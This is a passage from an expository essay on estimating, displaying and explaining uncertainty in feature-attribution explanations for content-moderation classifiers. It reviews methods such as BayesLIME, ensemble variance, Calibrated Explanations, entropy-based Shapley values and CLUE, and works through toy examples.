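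Another option is to keep withholding some explanations but choose which ones by a measure other than confidence. Stradiotti and colleagues trained a separate classifier, REX, to predict whether an explanation is good. It uses the attribution itself, its measured faithfulness and stability, and quality labels for earlier explanations. REX beat confidence and similarity on all five of their datasets, with AUROC between 0.67 and 0.99, and reached 0.64 on the football ratings. It withholds the prediction along with the explanation, which also addresses the objection that a flag shouldn't stand when its explanation is worthless.

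The plausibility labels are a problem for moderation, and not only because of their cost. The researchers simulated these judgements on the benchmark datasets, but a platform would need its reviewers to make them. An explanation can be implausible because it misdescribes the classifier, or because it correctly describes a classifier that relies on the wrong words. If a post about a chess game is flagged and the only highlighted word is "black", the absurdity of the explanation is the reviewer's best reason to dismiss the flag. A gate trained to remove implausible explanations would hide that reason, and if the flag remained, the reviewer would be worse off than with no gate.

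Measured stability doesn't have this drawback. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that a highlight which shifts under small changes to the text can reveal an unreliable prediction even when the uncertainty estimates are overconfident. Measuring stability means computing the explanation several times for each flag, so it saves no computation. But the platform can then show the reviewer how much each word's number varies instead of leaving a blank space.

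## Showing the explanation with its own margin of error

The main argument for showing an uncertain explanation with a margin of error is that withholding it hides both the highlighted word and the reason to doubt it. If a review tool shows "kill: +1.1, give or take 1.4", the reviewer can see that the highlight is weak evidence and still look at the word.

A second argument is that an attribution can be uncertain when the prediction is not, because models that agree on a flag can still explain it differently. Suppose that "kill" and "knife" almost always occur together in a classifier's training data. The data then settle how much the two words should weigh together, but not how to split the weight between them. Three training runs might produce these equally accurate models, here scoring a post that contains both words:

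| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| kill | +2.6 | −0.2 | +0.9 | +1.1 | 1.4 |
| knife | +1.4 | +4.2 | +3.1 | +2.9 | 1.4 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Confidence score | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |

The models all agree on the flag, but one standard deviation either side of the mean contribution of "kill" spans −0.3 to +2.5, so even its sign is uncertain. The two words together contribute 4.0 in every model, though, so a reviewer who saw only their separate margins of 1.4 would think the case for the flag is weaker than it is.

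Error in an attribution can come from the choice among equally good models, from the random sampling that many explanation methods use, and from differences between the methods' results. More sampling reduces only the sampling error.

### Random sampling in the explainer

LIME and the usual version of SHAP pick their altered copies of the item at random, so a second run gives somewhat different numbers. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, estimate this variation by treating the explanation as a statistical regression:

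$$y = \phi^{T} z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

Here $z$ records which words an altered copy keeps, $y$ is the classifier's score for that copy, and $\phi$ holds the attributions. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ sets how much each copy counts in the fit. LIME gives more weight to copies closer to the original, so the model allows larger errors on distant ones. The software starts with almost no assumptions about $\phi$ and updates its estimate with each copy's score. This produces a probability distribution for each attribution, centred on the number ordinary LIME would give. The software draws repeatedly from this distribution and reports a credible interval, the range that holds 95% of the draws. This version is BayesLIME, and BayesSHAP uses SHAP's weights for $\pi_x(z)$ instead.

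In one example, Slack and colleagues explained a prediction of whether a defendant would be rearrested. With 100 altered copies, the intervals overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important. With 2,000 copies they were narrow enough to put the defendant's sex first. After a small trial of $S$ copies, the software can also estimate how many more it needs for a margin of $\pm W$ at 95%:

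$$G = \frac{4 s^2}{\bar{\pi}\,(W/1.96)^2} - S$$

where $s^2$ is the average squared error of the fit and $\bar\pi$ the average weight. Halving the margin takes four times as many copies in total. On images of handwritten digits, the requirement at the stricter settings varied from 200 copies to 20,000.

To test the intervals, Slack and colleagues computed them from 100 copies and checked how often they contained the value computed from 10,000 copies. The 95% intervals contained it between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time for BayesLIME, depending on the dataset, and between 87.9% and 98.4% for BayesSHAP. That is good coverage, but the test compares the method with its own answer for the same model after more sampling. The intervals estimate how much the explanation would change with more sampling, but the explanation may still not reflect what the model used. With unlimited copies, the intervals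 shrink to zero width even if a linear fit describes the classifier badly. BayesLIME reports the quality of the fit separately.

Model A in the table is linear, so an explainer applied to the sum behind its score would report +2.6 with an interval of almost zero width. The reviewer could not tell from that interval that Model B gives the same word −0.2.

A platform should usually remove sampling error instead of showing it, since a reviewer can do nothing about it and the software can run more copies. This takes more compute with a large guard model, which has to process every copy. Slack and colleagues reduce the number of copies needed by choosing those whose scores the current explanation predicts with the least certainty. On photographs of French bulldogs, explanations settled after a couple of hundred copies chosen this way, compared with over 1,000 chosen at random.

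### The choice among equally good models

The direct way to measure the effect of model choice is to train several models and explain each one. In *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues retrain a classifier with different starting values and different subsets of the training data, keeping everything else fixed. They compute each feature's attribution for an item under every model, then report the mean and variance across models. They criticise the interval of Slack and colleagues because it assumes that only one suitable model exists.

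They also prove that the Shapley values of an averaged ensemble equal the average of its members' Shapley values. If a platform averages the outputs of Models A, B and C, then +1.1 is an exact attribution for its classifier. If it runs Model A alone, the exact attribution is +2.6, and the 1.4 indicates how weakly the training data support that number, not an error in it. A display that shows "+2.6 ± 1.4" without explaining this would suggest that the attribution for Model A is inexact.

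Shaikhina and colleagues used census data to compare ordinary items with those on which the ensemble's models disagreed strongly or the ensemble had unusually low confidence. With decision trees and exact Shapley values, the average variance of the attributions was more than five times as high for the uncertain items as for the ordinary ones. Some of that increase is arithmetic, because attributions that add up to different outputs must differ.

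Their estimates of the variance kept improving up to about 60 models. A platform could retrain a small text classifier that many times, but few could retrain a large guard model as often. The margin of error can also be narrow because all the models make the same mistake.

### Disagreement between explanation methods

Even with one model and unlimited sampling, explanation methods often disagree, as Krishna and colleagues found. To measure the disagreement for a single flag, the software can run several methods and compare the words each ranks highest. *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) describes two of Krishna's measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also hold the same position. If one method ranks "kill", "knife" and "him" highest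 and another ranks "knife", "kill" and "tonight", their feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0.

It would be a mistake to convert a disagreement between attribution methods into a margin of error. Random samples are drawn from one distribution, so their average estimates a property of that distribution. Two attribution methods that treat an absent word differently measure different things, and the average of their results need not measure either. The tool could instead name the method and its reference text, and mark the words that rank highest under every method it ran.

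The margin of error can also depend on the explanation method. Shaikhina and colleagues explained neural networks on the census data with integrated gradients and with SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of the input. With integrated gradients, the average variance was more than twice as high for uncertain items as for ordinary ones, but with SmoothGrad it was nearly the same for both. The margins would therefore alert a reviewer to the uncertain items only with integrated gradients.

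### Explanations near a complicated boundary

A fixed model can also give similar items different explanations. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two patients with nearly the same cholesterol and sodium intake and the same predicted diagnosis. The line between the two diagnoses is so irregular near them that cholesterol is the top feature for one patient and sodium for the other. BayesLIME would not detect this problem if each patient's explanation were stable when repeated.

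Their method begins by explaining a set of items with any attribution method and collecting points on the decision boundary, where the classifier's score is exactly 0.5. It then measures the distance between boundary points along the boundary itself. A straight boundary gives the shortest possible distance and a winding one a longer distance. Two items count as similar if the boundary points near them are a short distance apart by this measure. Finally, a Gaussian process, a form of regression that predicts a value from similar cases and reports how uncertain the prediction is, estimates the uncertainty of a new item's attribution. If the software has explained only one neighbour, and the scale is set so that every item has a similarity of 1 to itself, the formula reduces to

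$$V = 1 - \frac{k^2}{1 + \sigma^2}$$

where $k$ is the similarity to the neighbour and $\sigma^2$ the sampling error of its explanation, which could come from BayesLIME. With a similarity of 0.9 and no sampling error, the uncertainty is 0.19. An irregular boundary that lowers the similarity to 0.3 raises the uncertainty to 0.91. Returning to a similarity of 0.9 and adding a sampling error of 0.2 gives 0.33.

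A reviewer can use this number to judge how far the explanation would carry over to a similar post, so it reflects the explanation's stability more than its accuracy. Hill and colleagues tested the method on tables and images. Text is harder because one post can't be changed gradually into another, so the software would probably have to trace the boundary in the model's internal representation of the text.

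### Calibrated Explanations

*Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2023) starts from the probability that the prediction is right and puts an interval around it. It uses Venn-Abers calibration, which *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (2024) describes in detail. The platform keeps a set of labelled items that it did not use for training. The software adds each new item to that set twice, once labelled harmless and once labelled a violation. Each time, it fits a non-decreasing step function that maps scores to probabilities. The two fits give a lower and an upper probability for the new item.

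Suppose the function groups the new post with four labelled posts, three of which broke the rules. If the new post is harmless, three of the five broke the rules, and if it is a violation, four of the five did, so the interval is 0.60 to 0.80. With forty labelled posts, thirty of them violations, the interval is 30/41 to 31/41, or 0.73 to 0.76. The width shows how many labelled posts with similar scores the platform has.

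The software generates the explanation by changing one feature at a time and calculating a new interval for each altered item. Comparing these intervals with the original shows how much the feature affects the calibrated probability and how certain that effect is. For instance, the reviewer would see that replacing "kill" lowers the chance of a violation from about 0.75 to somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5.

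The technique could extend to guard models, which answer the yes-or-no question "does this post break the rule?" *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) applies Venn-Abers calibration to the yes-or-no answers of Llama 2, a language model. The paper notes that the guarantee depends on the labelled and new items being exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order. On the gaming forum where most posts scored 0.88 were harmless, labelled posts from elsewhere would have produced a narrow interval around the wrong probability. The procedure also uses only one trained model, so it would not reveal that Models A, B and C disagree about "kill".

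### Showing or suppressing uncertain attributions

Better estimates help only if reviewers use them well. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, tested this with people who judged the quality of wine from five chemical measurements. The uncertainty came from the measurements, so if the alcohol reading might be off by 1%, the attribution to alcohol is uncertain too.

Their "Show" design calculates the attributions for many possible readings and displays the spread. Their "Suppress" design changes the attributions, so that the explanation depends less on doubtful readings. It adds a penalty to the error that LIME minimises when it fits a linear model $g$ to the predictor $f$:

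$$\sum_{x} c(x)\,\bigl(f(x) - g(x)\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{d} \bigl(\sigma_d w_d\bigr)^2$$

The first part is LIME's usual error, weighted by closeness $c(x)$. The second part penalises each weight $w_d$ in proportion to the squared uncertainty $\sigma_d$ of its measurement, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. In one example, the attribution to alcohol fell from +2.5 to +1.3 and the one to vinegar taint went from −1.2 to −0.5, while two of the three measurements that were certain gained weight. The total rose from 2.3 to 2.6, so suppression can also change the displayed overall score. A combined design suppresses the attributions and then shows the remaining uncertainty.

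In simulations on data for 1,599 red wines, Wang and colleagues added noise to two of the measurements and compared the suppressed explanation's output for the noisy wine with the model's prediction for the original wine. Suppression was most likely to help where the ordinary explanation had matched the model poorly. An explanation can score well on this test by ignoring noise that the model reacts to. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also tried adding the penalty while training the model so that it relied less on noisy readings. The two approaches produced explanations more than five times closer to each other than to the unsuppressed ones.

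They next interviewed 12 people from a university. Most understood the attributions, and several liked seeing where the uncertainty in the overall score came from. One had taken that uncertainty for a random guess until she saw the margins for each measurement. Others misused the margins. One participant added them to the uncertainty in the overall score, which already included them. Another thought vinegar taint should have counted in a wine's favour, saw its attribution of −0.1 ± 1.0, and raised her estimate by a full point. Two people considered only the worst case.

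The main experiment's analysis covered 131 online participants. There were five displays, four with explanations and one without. Each participant used two of them and judged 15 wines with each. All the wines were close to the threshold for acceptance. The table gives the results for the four displays with explanations. Trust and helpfulness are rated on a scale where 1 means "slightly agree" and 2 means "agree". A dash marks a result that did not differ significantly from plain attributions.

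| Display | Seconds per wine | Correct out of 15 | Trust | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attributions | 15.3 | 12.6 | 1.35 | 1.86 |
| Show | 18.3 | 12.0 (—) | — | — |
| Suppress | — | 13.9 | 1.92 | 2.26 |
| Suppress and show | — | 13.6 (—) | 1.87 | 2.30 |

Showing the margins made people take about 20% longer and did not improve their decisions. Suppression improved decisions without taking people more time. Wang and colleagues think that large margins worry people and slow them down, while suppression leaves smaller margins that they can use. Confidence rose most among participants who disliked uncertainty, from an average rating of 0.64 with plain attributions to 1.86 with suppression. When these participants saw full margins, they departed from the system's score by 3.6 points, compared with 2.1 for participants who tolerated uncertainty.

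But the system was on the right side of the threshold for every wine in the experiment, so anything that made people follow it more closely would have raised their accuracy. Suppression did bring people's scores closer to the system's. The same effect could be harmful when a reviewer's job includes catching wrong flags. Wang and colleagues expect suppression to produce misplaced trust when the system is wrong, but they did not test this. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against showing margins, because it included no cases where hesitating to follow the system would have improved accuracy.

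Text also lacks the kind of uncertainty they studied. A post either contains "kill" or it doesn't, unless the words come from an automatic transcript or from text in an image. A platform could instead shrink attributions that vary between models, but the display would then understate how much the deployed classifier relied on those words. If Model A flags a post because it gives "kill" an attribution of +2.6, showing +1.1 hides part of the fault that a reviewer might have noticed.

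Suppression should be moderate for the same reason. In the interviews, strong suppression moved one wine's alcohol attribution from −6.1 to −0.1, and a participant pointed out that the alcohol reading was still far from a good wine's. Another wanted uncertain attributions reduced by at most half. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the unsuppressed explanation as the main display, offering the suppressed one beside it, and letting users adjust the strength.

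### Large attributions and certain attributions

A tool that highlights only the largest attributions does not necessarily show the most reliable ones. Madaan and colleagues ran an explainer 100 times on each of 100 items and correlated each feature's attribution with its variation between runs. The average correlation was 0.128 on medical records of diabetes risk and 0.010 on an artificial dataset, so large attributions were no more certain than small ones in absolute terms.

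Large attributions can still be more certain relative to their size. If every word has a margin of error of 0.3, an attribution of +2.0 is clearly positive and one of +0.2 is not, even though size and uncertainty are uncorrelated. That result also covers only sampling error, not disagreement between models. In the three-model example, "kill" has the largest attribution in Model A, but the models disagree on its sign.

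Madaan and colleagues wanted important features to have the smallest margins of error, so they changed LIME to sample more widely along those features. On the diabetes data, the standard deviation of the top feature's attribution fell from 0.011 to 0.009, but the average standard deviation for the top two features rose slightly.

### The objection that reviewers misread margins

The interviews support the objection that people who see a margin may use it to justify what they already believed. The participant who added a point for vinegar taint did this, and a reviewer who suspects a user could do the same by reading "kill: +1.1 ± 1.4" as +2.5. Of the 270 people who attempted the online experiment, 123 either failed the opening quiz or did not finish the study. Many people in a pilot had trouble with plots of the full distribution, so Wang and colleagues replaced the plots with a single number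 after a ± sign.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that people also misread a number shown without a margin, by treating it as exact. Professional reviewers see the same display every day, and a platform can train them with past flags whose outcomes are known. Pilot participants screened for their ability to read graphs trusted the system more when they saw the full distributions. Cresswell warns that high uncertainty about explanations can erode trust, but some loss of trust is appropriate when a flag is doubtful.

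This reply is plausible, but it depends heavily on training, and none of these experiments tested trained reviewers on real flags. A platform can make the task easier by showing fewer numbers. For the post with "kill" and "knife", the tool could highlight the two words as a pair worth +4.0, with a note that the training data are not enough to tell which of them matters. The reviewer then sees what is certain and what is not, without having to interpret an interval.

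## Explaining the uncertainty instead of the flag

The right response to a doubtful flag depends on why it is doubtful. If "kill presentation" was a reply in a conversation that the classifier wasn't given, the reviewer should read the conversation. If the post is in a dialect that is rare in the training data, someone who speaks the dialect should read it. If the rule on threats doesn't cover figures of speech, more reading won't help, and the policy writers have to decide. Highlighted words don't show the reviewer which of these cases applies, even with margins of error.

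*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) argues that software should explain a confident prediction in the usual way, but explain the uncertainty instead when the model is unsure, because an explanation of an uncertain prediction may reflect accidents of training. This is also the main argument for withholding the explanation. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) proposes explaining the uncertainty first and then the prediction. That order suits moderation better, because the reviewer of a long conversation still has to find the passage that triggered the flag.

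### Dividing the entropy among the words

The Shapley formula can divide up any quantity that depends on which words are present. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the entropy of the model's output. In the paper's example with two features, $X$ and $Z$, the outcome is normally distributed with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. Ordinary Shapley values give $Z$ zero credit because the prediction depends only on $X$, even though $Z$ determines how far off the prediction is likely to be.

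In their experiments, the value of a set of words $S$ is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(p(x')) \mid x'_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The software keeps the words in $S$, fills in the rest from reference texts, and averages the entropy of the classifier's outputs. The attributions add up to the item's entropy minus the average entropy of the reference texts. A word with a positive value therefore makes the prediction more uncertain than average. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to models with several outputs, where a feature can affect the uncertainty of each output or the dependence between them.

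For the toy classifier, with an empty text as the reference, the values are:

| Words present | Confidence score | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| kill | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| presentation | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| kill, presentation | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| you | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| kill, you | 0.88 | 0.53 |

In "kill presentation", "kill" adds 0.41 bits of entropy if it comes first and 0.61 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, +0.51. "Presentation" removes 0.14 bits if it comes first and adds 0.06 if it comes second, for a value of −0.04. "Kill" caused both the flag and the doubt. Without it the post would be clearly harmless, and adding it raises the score to the threshold and the entropy to its maximum.

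The −0.04 is misleading because it is an average that includes the effect of "presentation" in a text without "kill", which isn't the text under review. Next to "kill", "presentation" adds a little uncertainty, and a person would point to it as the reason to doubt that the post is a threat.

For "kill you", both values are zero. Either word alone raises the entropy from 0.53 bits to 0.94, and adding the other brings it back to 0.53, so each word's effects average to zero. A reviewer who sees no highlights can't tell whether the words have no effect on the uncertainty or large effects that cancel. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over combinations makes the values harder to interpret.

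The entropy of a single yes-or-no classifier depends only on its score, so explaining the entropy is just another way of explaining the score. In the example with $X$ and $Z$, the spread can vary while the mean stays the same, but a single score has no separate spread.

Watson and colleagues give two examples from real text, both film reviews whose sentiment was hard for a language model to classify. In one, the uncertainty came from the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained", and in the other it came partly from "laughing and crying". People might hesitate at the same places, but two examples don't show how often the method identifies such places.

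The method might also help a platform decide which missing context to fetch, such as the previous message or the account's history. Watson and colleagues deleted half of the values from an artificial dataset in which five of ten features drove the uncertainty, then ranked the features by their attributions. The ranking separated those five features from the other five with an AUROC of 0.68.

### Uncertainty from gaps in the training data

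With several models, the software can attribute the epistemic part of the entropy on its own. Suppose three versions of the toy classifier differ only in their weight for "presentation", which is +2.0, −0.5 and −3.0. They score "kill presentation" at 0.93, 0.52 and 0.08. The mean is 0.51, and the total uncertainty is 1.00 bit as before, but now 0.41 bits of it are epistemic.

The models agree on the empty text and on "kill" alone, so epistemic uncertainty is zero for both, but it is 0.23 bits for "presentation" alone. The Shapley values are +0.32 for "presentation" and +0.09 for "kill". The highlight has moved to the word that the training data didn't cover, so an engineer can see which examples to collect. A platform that wants to find unfamiliar dialect should attribute epistemic uncertainty rather than total uncertainty.

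Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, start from the variance of the models' predictions. They compute an ordinary attribution for each model and then the covariance between every pair of features. If the attributions $\phi_i$ add up to the output apart from a constant, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{output}) = \sum_i \sum_j \operatorname{Cov}(\phi_i, \phi_j)$$

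In the earlier example with "kill" and "knife", three models agreed on the flag but split the weight between the words differently. Each word's attribution has a variance of about 2.0, and their covariance is −2.0. The formula includes the covariance twice, so the total is zero, as it should be when the models agree. A tool that showed only the two variances would mark both words as sources of doubt about the flag.

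In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use only the variances of single features. They estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and a variant of it. On the Wine Quality data, they moved one measurement to four standard deviations above its average and checked whether it rose in the ranking of sources of uncertainty. The score is the improvement in rank divided by the old rank, so a move from fourth to first gives 0.75.

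Integrated gradients scored about 0.7, SHAP −0.5 and LIME −2.0. The negative scores mean that the altered measurement moved down the ranking on average. SHAP and LIME use random sampling, which adds variation unrelated to the model's uncertainty. Repeating SHAP with a different random seed produced a ranking that had almost no correlation with the first.

Schiller and colleagues inverted patches of pixels in images of handwritten digits, and all four attribution methods they tried scored below zero. The attribution methods may not be the cause, because the test assumes that a strange value makes the network less certain. A network that ignores the altered pixels, or is wrongly confident about them, would also produce a low score.

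### Changes that would make the classifier certain

CLUE, the method of Antorán and colleagues, looks for a small, realistic change to the item that would make the model certain. If software changes the pixels of an image directly to reduce uncertainty, it tends to produce noise about which the model happens to be confident. Antorán and colleagues therefore train a second model, an autoencoder, which compresses each item into a short code $z$ and rebuilds it as $g(z)$. The software searches for the code that minimises

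$$\mathcal{L}(z) = H\bigl(y \mid g(z)\bigr) + d\bigl(g(z), x_0\bigr)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the rebuilt item, and the second is its distance from the original item $x_0$. The search starts from the original's code and takes at most 35 steps. The software then shows the user what changed.

For "kill presentation", removing "kill" lowers the entropy from 1.00 to 0.39 bits and the score to 0.08. Adding "you" lowers the entropy to 0.69 bits but raises the score to 0.82. A reviewer who saw only one of these changes would not know that the doubt can also be resolved in the other direction. *δ-CLUE* (2021) generates a varied set of changes for the same item. A reviewer who saw both changes would know to check whether the post is aimed at anyone, which is more helpful than another highlight on "kill".

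Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE on tabular data and images, not text. They trained a generative model on real data and drew artificial data from it, so that they knew the true uncertainty and could measure whether a suggested change reduced it or only exploited a weakness in the classifier. On a score that combines this reduction with the size of the change, CLUE was best in four of ten comparisons, including both comparisons on handwritten digits. A rival method that replaces selected features with their expected values was also best in four.

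They also ran a user study with ten machine-learning graduate students for each of four methods. Each student saw one item the model was uncertain about and one it was certain about, then predicted whether the model would be certain about a third. Students were right 82% of the time when CLUE generated the item the model was certain about, 62% when a person picked a similar item or the item was picked at random, and 53% when a simple linear approximation produced it.

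The study is good evidence that CLUE helps people predict when a model will be uncertain. But the students did not judge whether any prediction was right, and no group saw an ordinary explanation of the prediction. The results therefore don't show that explaining the uncertainty helps a reviewer more than explaining the flag.

### Features that drive aleatoric uncertainty

CLUE needs a generative model and a separate search for every item. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, propose something simpler for models that predict a number. They add a second output to the network, so that it predicts a variance $\sigma^2$ as well as a mean $\mu$, and train it to minimise

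$$\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The first term penalises a large variance everywhere, and the second penalises a small variance where the errors are large. The researchers then apply an ordinary attribution method, such as SHAP, to the variance output.

They tested this on data where they knew the source of the noise. Their synthetic dataset had 75 features, five of which controlled the noise. They also added five such features to three real datasets. The table gives the average share of these five features that each method found for a single item. InfoSHAP is their version of Watson's method for numerical predictions.

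| Dataset and type of noise | SHAP on the variance output | InfoSHAP | CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, simple | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Synthetic, complex | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Red wine, simple | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Red wine, complex | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Ailerons, simple | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Ailerons, complex | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| LSAT, simple | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| LSAT, complex | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.49 |

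CLUE did no better than chance on the synthetic data, since picking five of 75 features at random would find 7% of the right ones. The table is somewhat unfair to CLUE because it averages over all test items, and CLUE is meant only for uncertain ones. When Iversen and colleagues averaged the attributions over the 200 most uncertain synthetic items, CLUE found 85% of the noise features and InfoSHAP 60%. But CLUE gave all features similar importance, so a reviewer would have had trouble seeing which ones mattered. InfoSHAP also explained a different type of model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation method. The higher scores for complex noise on some real datasets may be due to more training data, because the researchers copied each training example 50 times with fresh noise for those tests.

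Iversen and colleagues also tested the real data without added noise features. They disturbed the three features that each method ranked highest and measured how much worse the variance became at predicting the model's errors. On the Ailerons data, the correlation between the variance and the squared errors fell by 0.17 for SHAP on the variance output, 0.10 for InfoSHAP and 0.03 for CLUE. On the 1,599 red wines, the correlation hardly changed for any method. The researchers conclude that uncertainty is harder to learn and explain when data are scarce, which would matter for a rule with few labelled violations.

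The choice of attribution method also mattered. For images where one digit set the mean and another set the noise, layer-wise relevance propagation assigned 94% of the relevance to the noise digit, while integrated gradients assigned it 38%.

A yes-or-no classifier has no separate variance to explain, so Iversen and colleagues suggest explaining its entropy. A platform with several labels per post could instead add an output that predicts how much annotators will disagree. Attributing that output to the words in a post should identify the ones that cause the disagreement, though none of the studies described here tested this design.

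### Labels for the cause of the doubt

These methods all point to parts of the item, so they can't show that context is missing or a rule is unclear. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) let a language model give the reason for its uncertainty. When asked whether a post or video falls under a rule, the model can answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". "Inconclusive evidence" is for gaps such as missing transcripts or unclear video frames. "Inconclusive definition" is for cases that the guidelines don't cover or definitions that conflict between regions.

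Cases labeled as having inconclusive evidence go to senior reviewers, while those labeled as having an inconclusive definition lead to a change in the guidelines or to retraining. The labels are closer to what a reviewer needs than a number for each word, and they require only one extra instruction to the model.

The evidence for the labels is indirect. Bachar and colleagues feed them into a second model that decides which items to escalate, and removing them raised costs, most visibly for two of Google's Gemini models. But the researchers removed both labels together, so the result suggests that a model's refusal to decide is informative without showing whether the stated reason is correct. A model could label every hard case "inconclusive evidence" and still help predict errors. The labels were also rare, covering less than 5% of the data.

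A direct test would have reviewers record what they were missing, without seeing the model's label, and then compare their notes with the label. A stronger test would supply the missing transcript or clarify the rule and check whether the model then reached the right answer. The ablation does neither, so a platform should treat the label as the model's guess about the cause of its uncertainty.

Bachar and colleagues equate inconclusive evidence with aleatoric uncertainty and inconclusive definitions with epistemic uncertainty. The standard definitions don't support this pairing:

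| Cause of the doubt | What would resolve it | Label | Type of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest of the conversation is missing | Reading the conversation | Inconclusive evidence | Aleatoric |
| The rule does not cover song lyrics | A decision by the policy writers | Inconclusive definition | Aleatoric |
| The training data lack a dialect | More examples of the dialect | None | Epistemic |

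The first row fits their pairing because training on more posts without their conversations wouldn't help, although reading this conversation would. The second row doesn't fit, because if the rule says nothing about song lyrics, annotators will label similar posts both ways, and more labels will reproduce the disagreement. Retraining helps only when the rule is clear and the model hasn't learned it. Combining these cases under one label could lead engineers to collect data when the policy writers need to make a decision.

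The third row is the ordinary case of epistemic uncertainty, and neither label describes it. A model that has never seen a slang term may not detect that it lacks information. It could then output "yes" or "no" with high confidence, or classify the evidence as inconclusive when a speaker of the dialect would find the post clear.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that an explanation of a wrong uncertainty estimate is itself wrong. On the gaming forum, the toy classifier scored "kill you" at 0.88, but only 40% of those posts were threats. The entropy of its score is 0.53 bits, whereas a score of 0.40 would give 0.97. The attribution divides up the wrong figure and gives both words zero. The real source of doubt is how players talk, which lies outside the post. A reviewer who knows the tool highlights sources of doubt may take the lack of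 highlights to mean that the flag is sound.

A platform can correct its scores before the software computes the entropy, but only if it has labels from the forum. The correction fixes the total, but a Shapley attribution also needs scores for posts with words removed, and Decker and colleagues found that common classifiers are badly calibrated on inputs like these.

An explanation of uncertainty can sometimes detect a shift in the data without labels. Watson and colleagues added noise to one feature in the test data of four tabular datasets, and that feature received large attributions. The method worked because the noise made the model's predictions more uncertain. The score stays at 0.88 on the gaming posts, so the same method would find nothing there.

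People can check a stated source of doubt even when the estimate behind it is inaccurate. If the tool marks "presentation" as the reason for doubt, the reviewer can read the post and decide whether it is office talk. Iversen and colleagues suggest that engineers look for features that affect the uncertainty when they shouldn't, which might reveal that a classifier is less certain about one group of users.

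Explaining the uncertainty works only when the classifier's output indicates some doubt. A false sign of doubt wastes a little of the reviewer's time, but a missing one can leave a wrong flag in place. A tool that explains uncertainty should therefore tell reviewers that a lack of highlighted doubt is not evidence that the flag is right.

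## Giving reasons for every flag, certain or not

A reviewer who distrusts a classifier's explanation can still read the post and judge it, but if the platform removes a post without giving a reason, the person who wrote it doesn't know which rule the platform applied, or to which words. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Explain the Flag* that many users get no explanation for removals and warning labels, and so cannot contest them.

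Reasons matter most for doubtful flags, since those are the most likely to be wrong. Suppose a platform uses a calibrated classifier and removes 1,000 posts, of which 900 scored about 0.97 and 100 about 0.55. About 27 removals in the high-scoring group and 45 in the low-scoring group would be mistakes. Withholding reasons for the low-scoring group may protect reviewers from misleading highlights, but withholding them from users too would leave 45 of the 72 people whose posts were wrongly removed with no stated reason to dispute on appeal.

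### Justification and cause

People use "explanation" to mean either the justification for a flag, which names the rule and the content that breaks it, or the cause, which is whatever in the post and the model produced the score.

We know what caused the flag on "kill presentation", down to the weight of each word, but those two words don't justify it because they don't threaten anybody. A flag can also be justified when its cause is uncertain. The three models that all scored a post with "kill" and "knife" at 0.88 gave different weights to the two words, so we don't know which one mattered. If the post read "I'll bring a knife tonight and kill him", a reviewer could still justify removing it by quoting the sentence and the rule on threats, without knowing how any model divided the weight.

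The argument for withholding explanations therefore applies only to the causes of a flag. Accidents of training can make an attribution arbitrary, but they don't affect a reason that a person writes after reading the post. Requiring a written reason is also a useful check, because if nobody at the platform can say which rule the post breaks and how, the platform should restore the post, whatever the classifier's score.

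One weakness of justifications is that the reviewer may look for a rule that fits a post the classifier has already flagged. Another is that every justification can be sound even when the classifier has a fault. For example, a classifier might catch insults written in one dialect and miss the same insults in another. Each removed post would break the rule on insults, and each user would get a correct reason, but the platform would treat speakers of the two dialects unequally. Only someone who studied the causes of the flags, or compared error rates between groups, would find out.

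### The Digital Services Act

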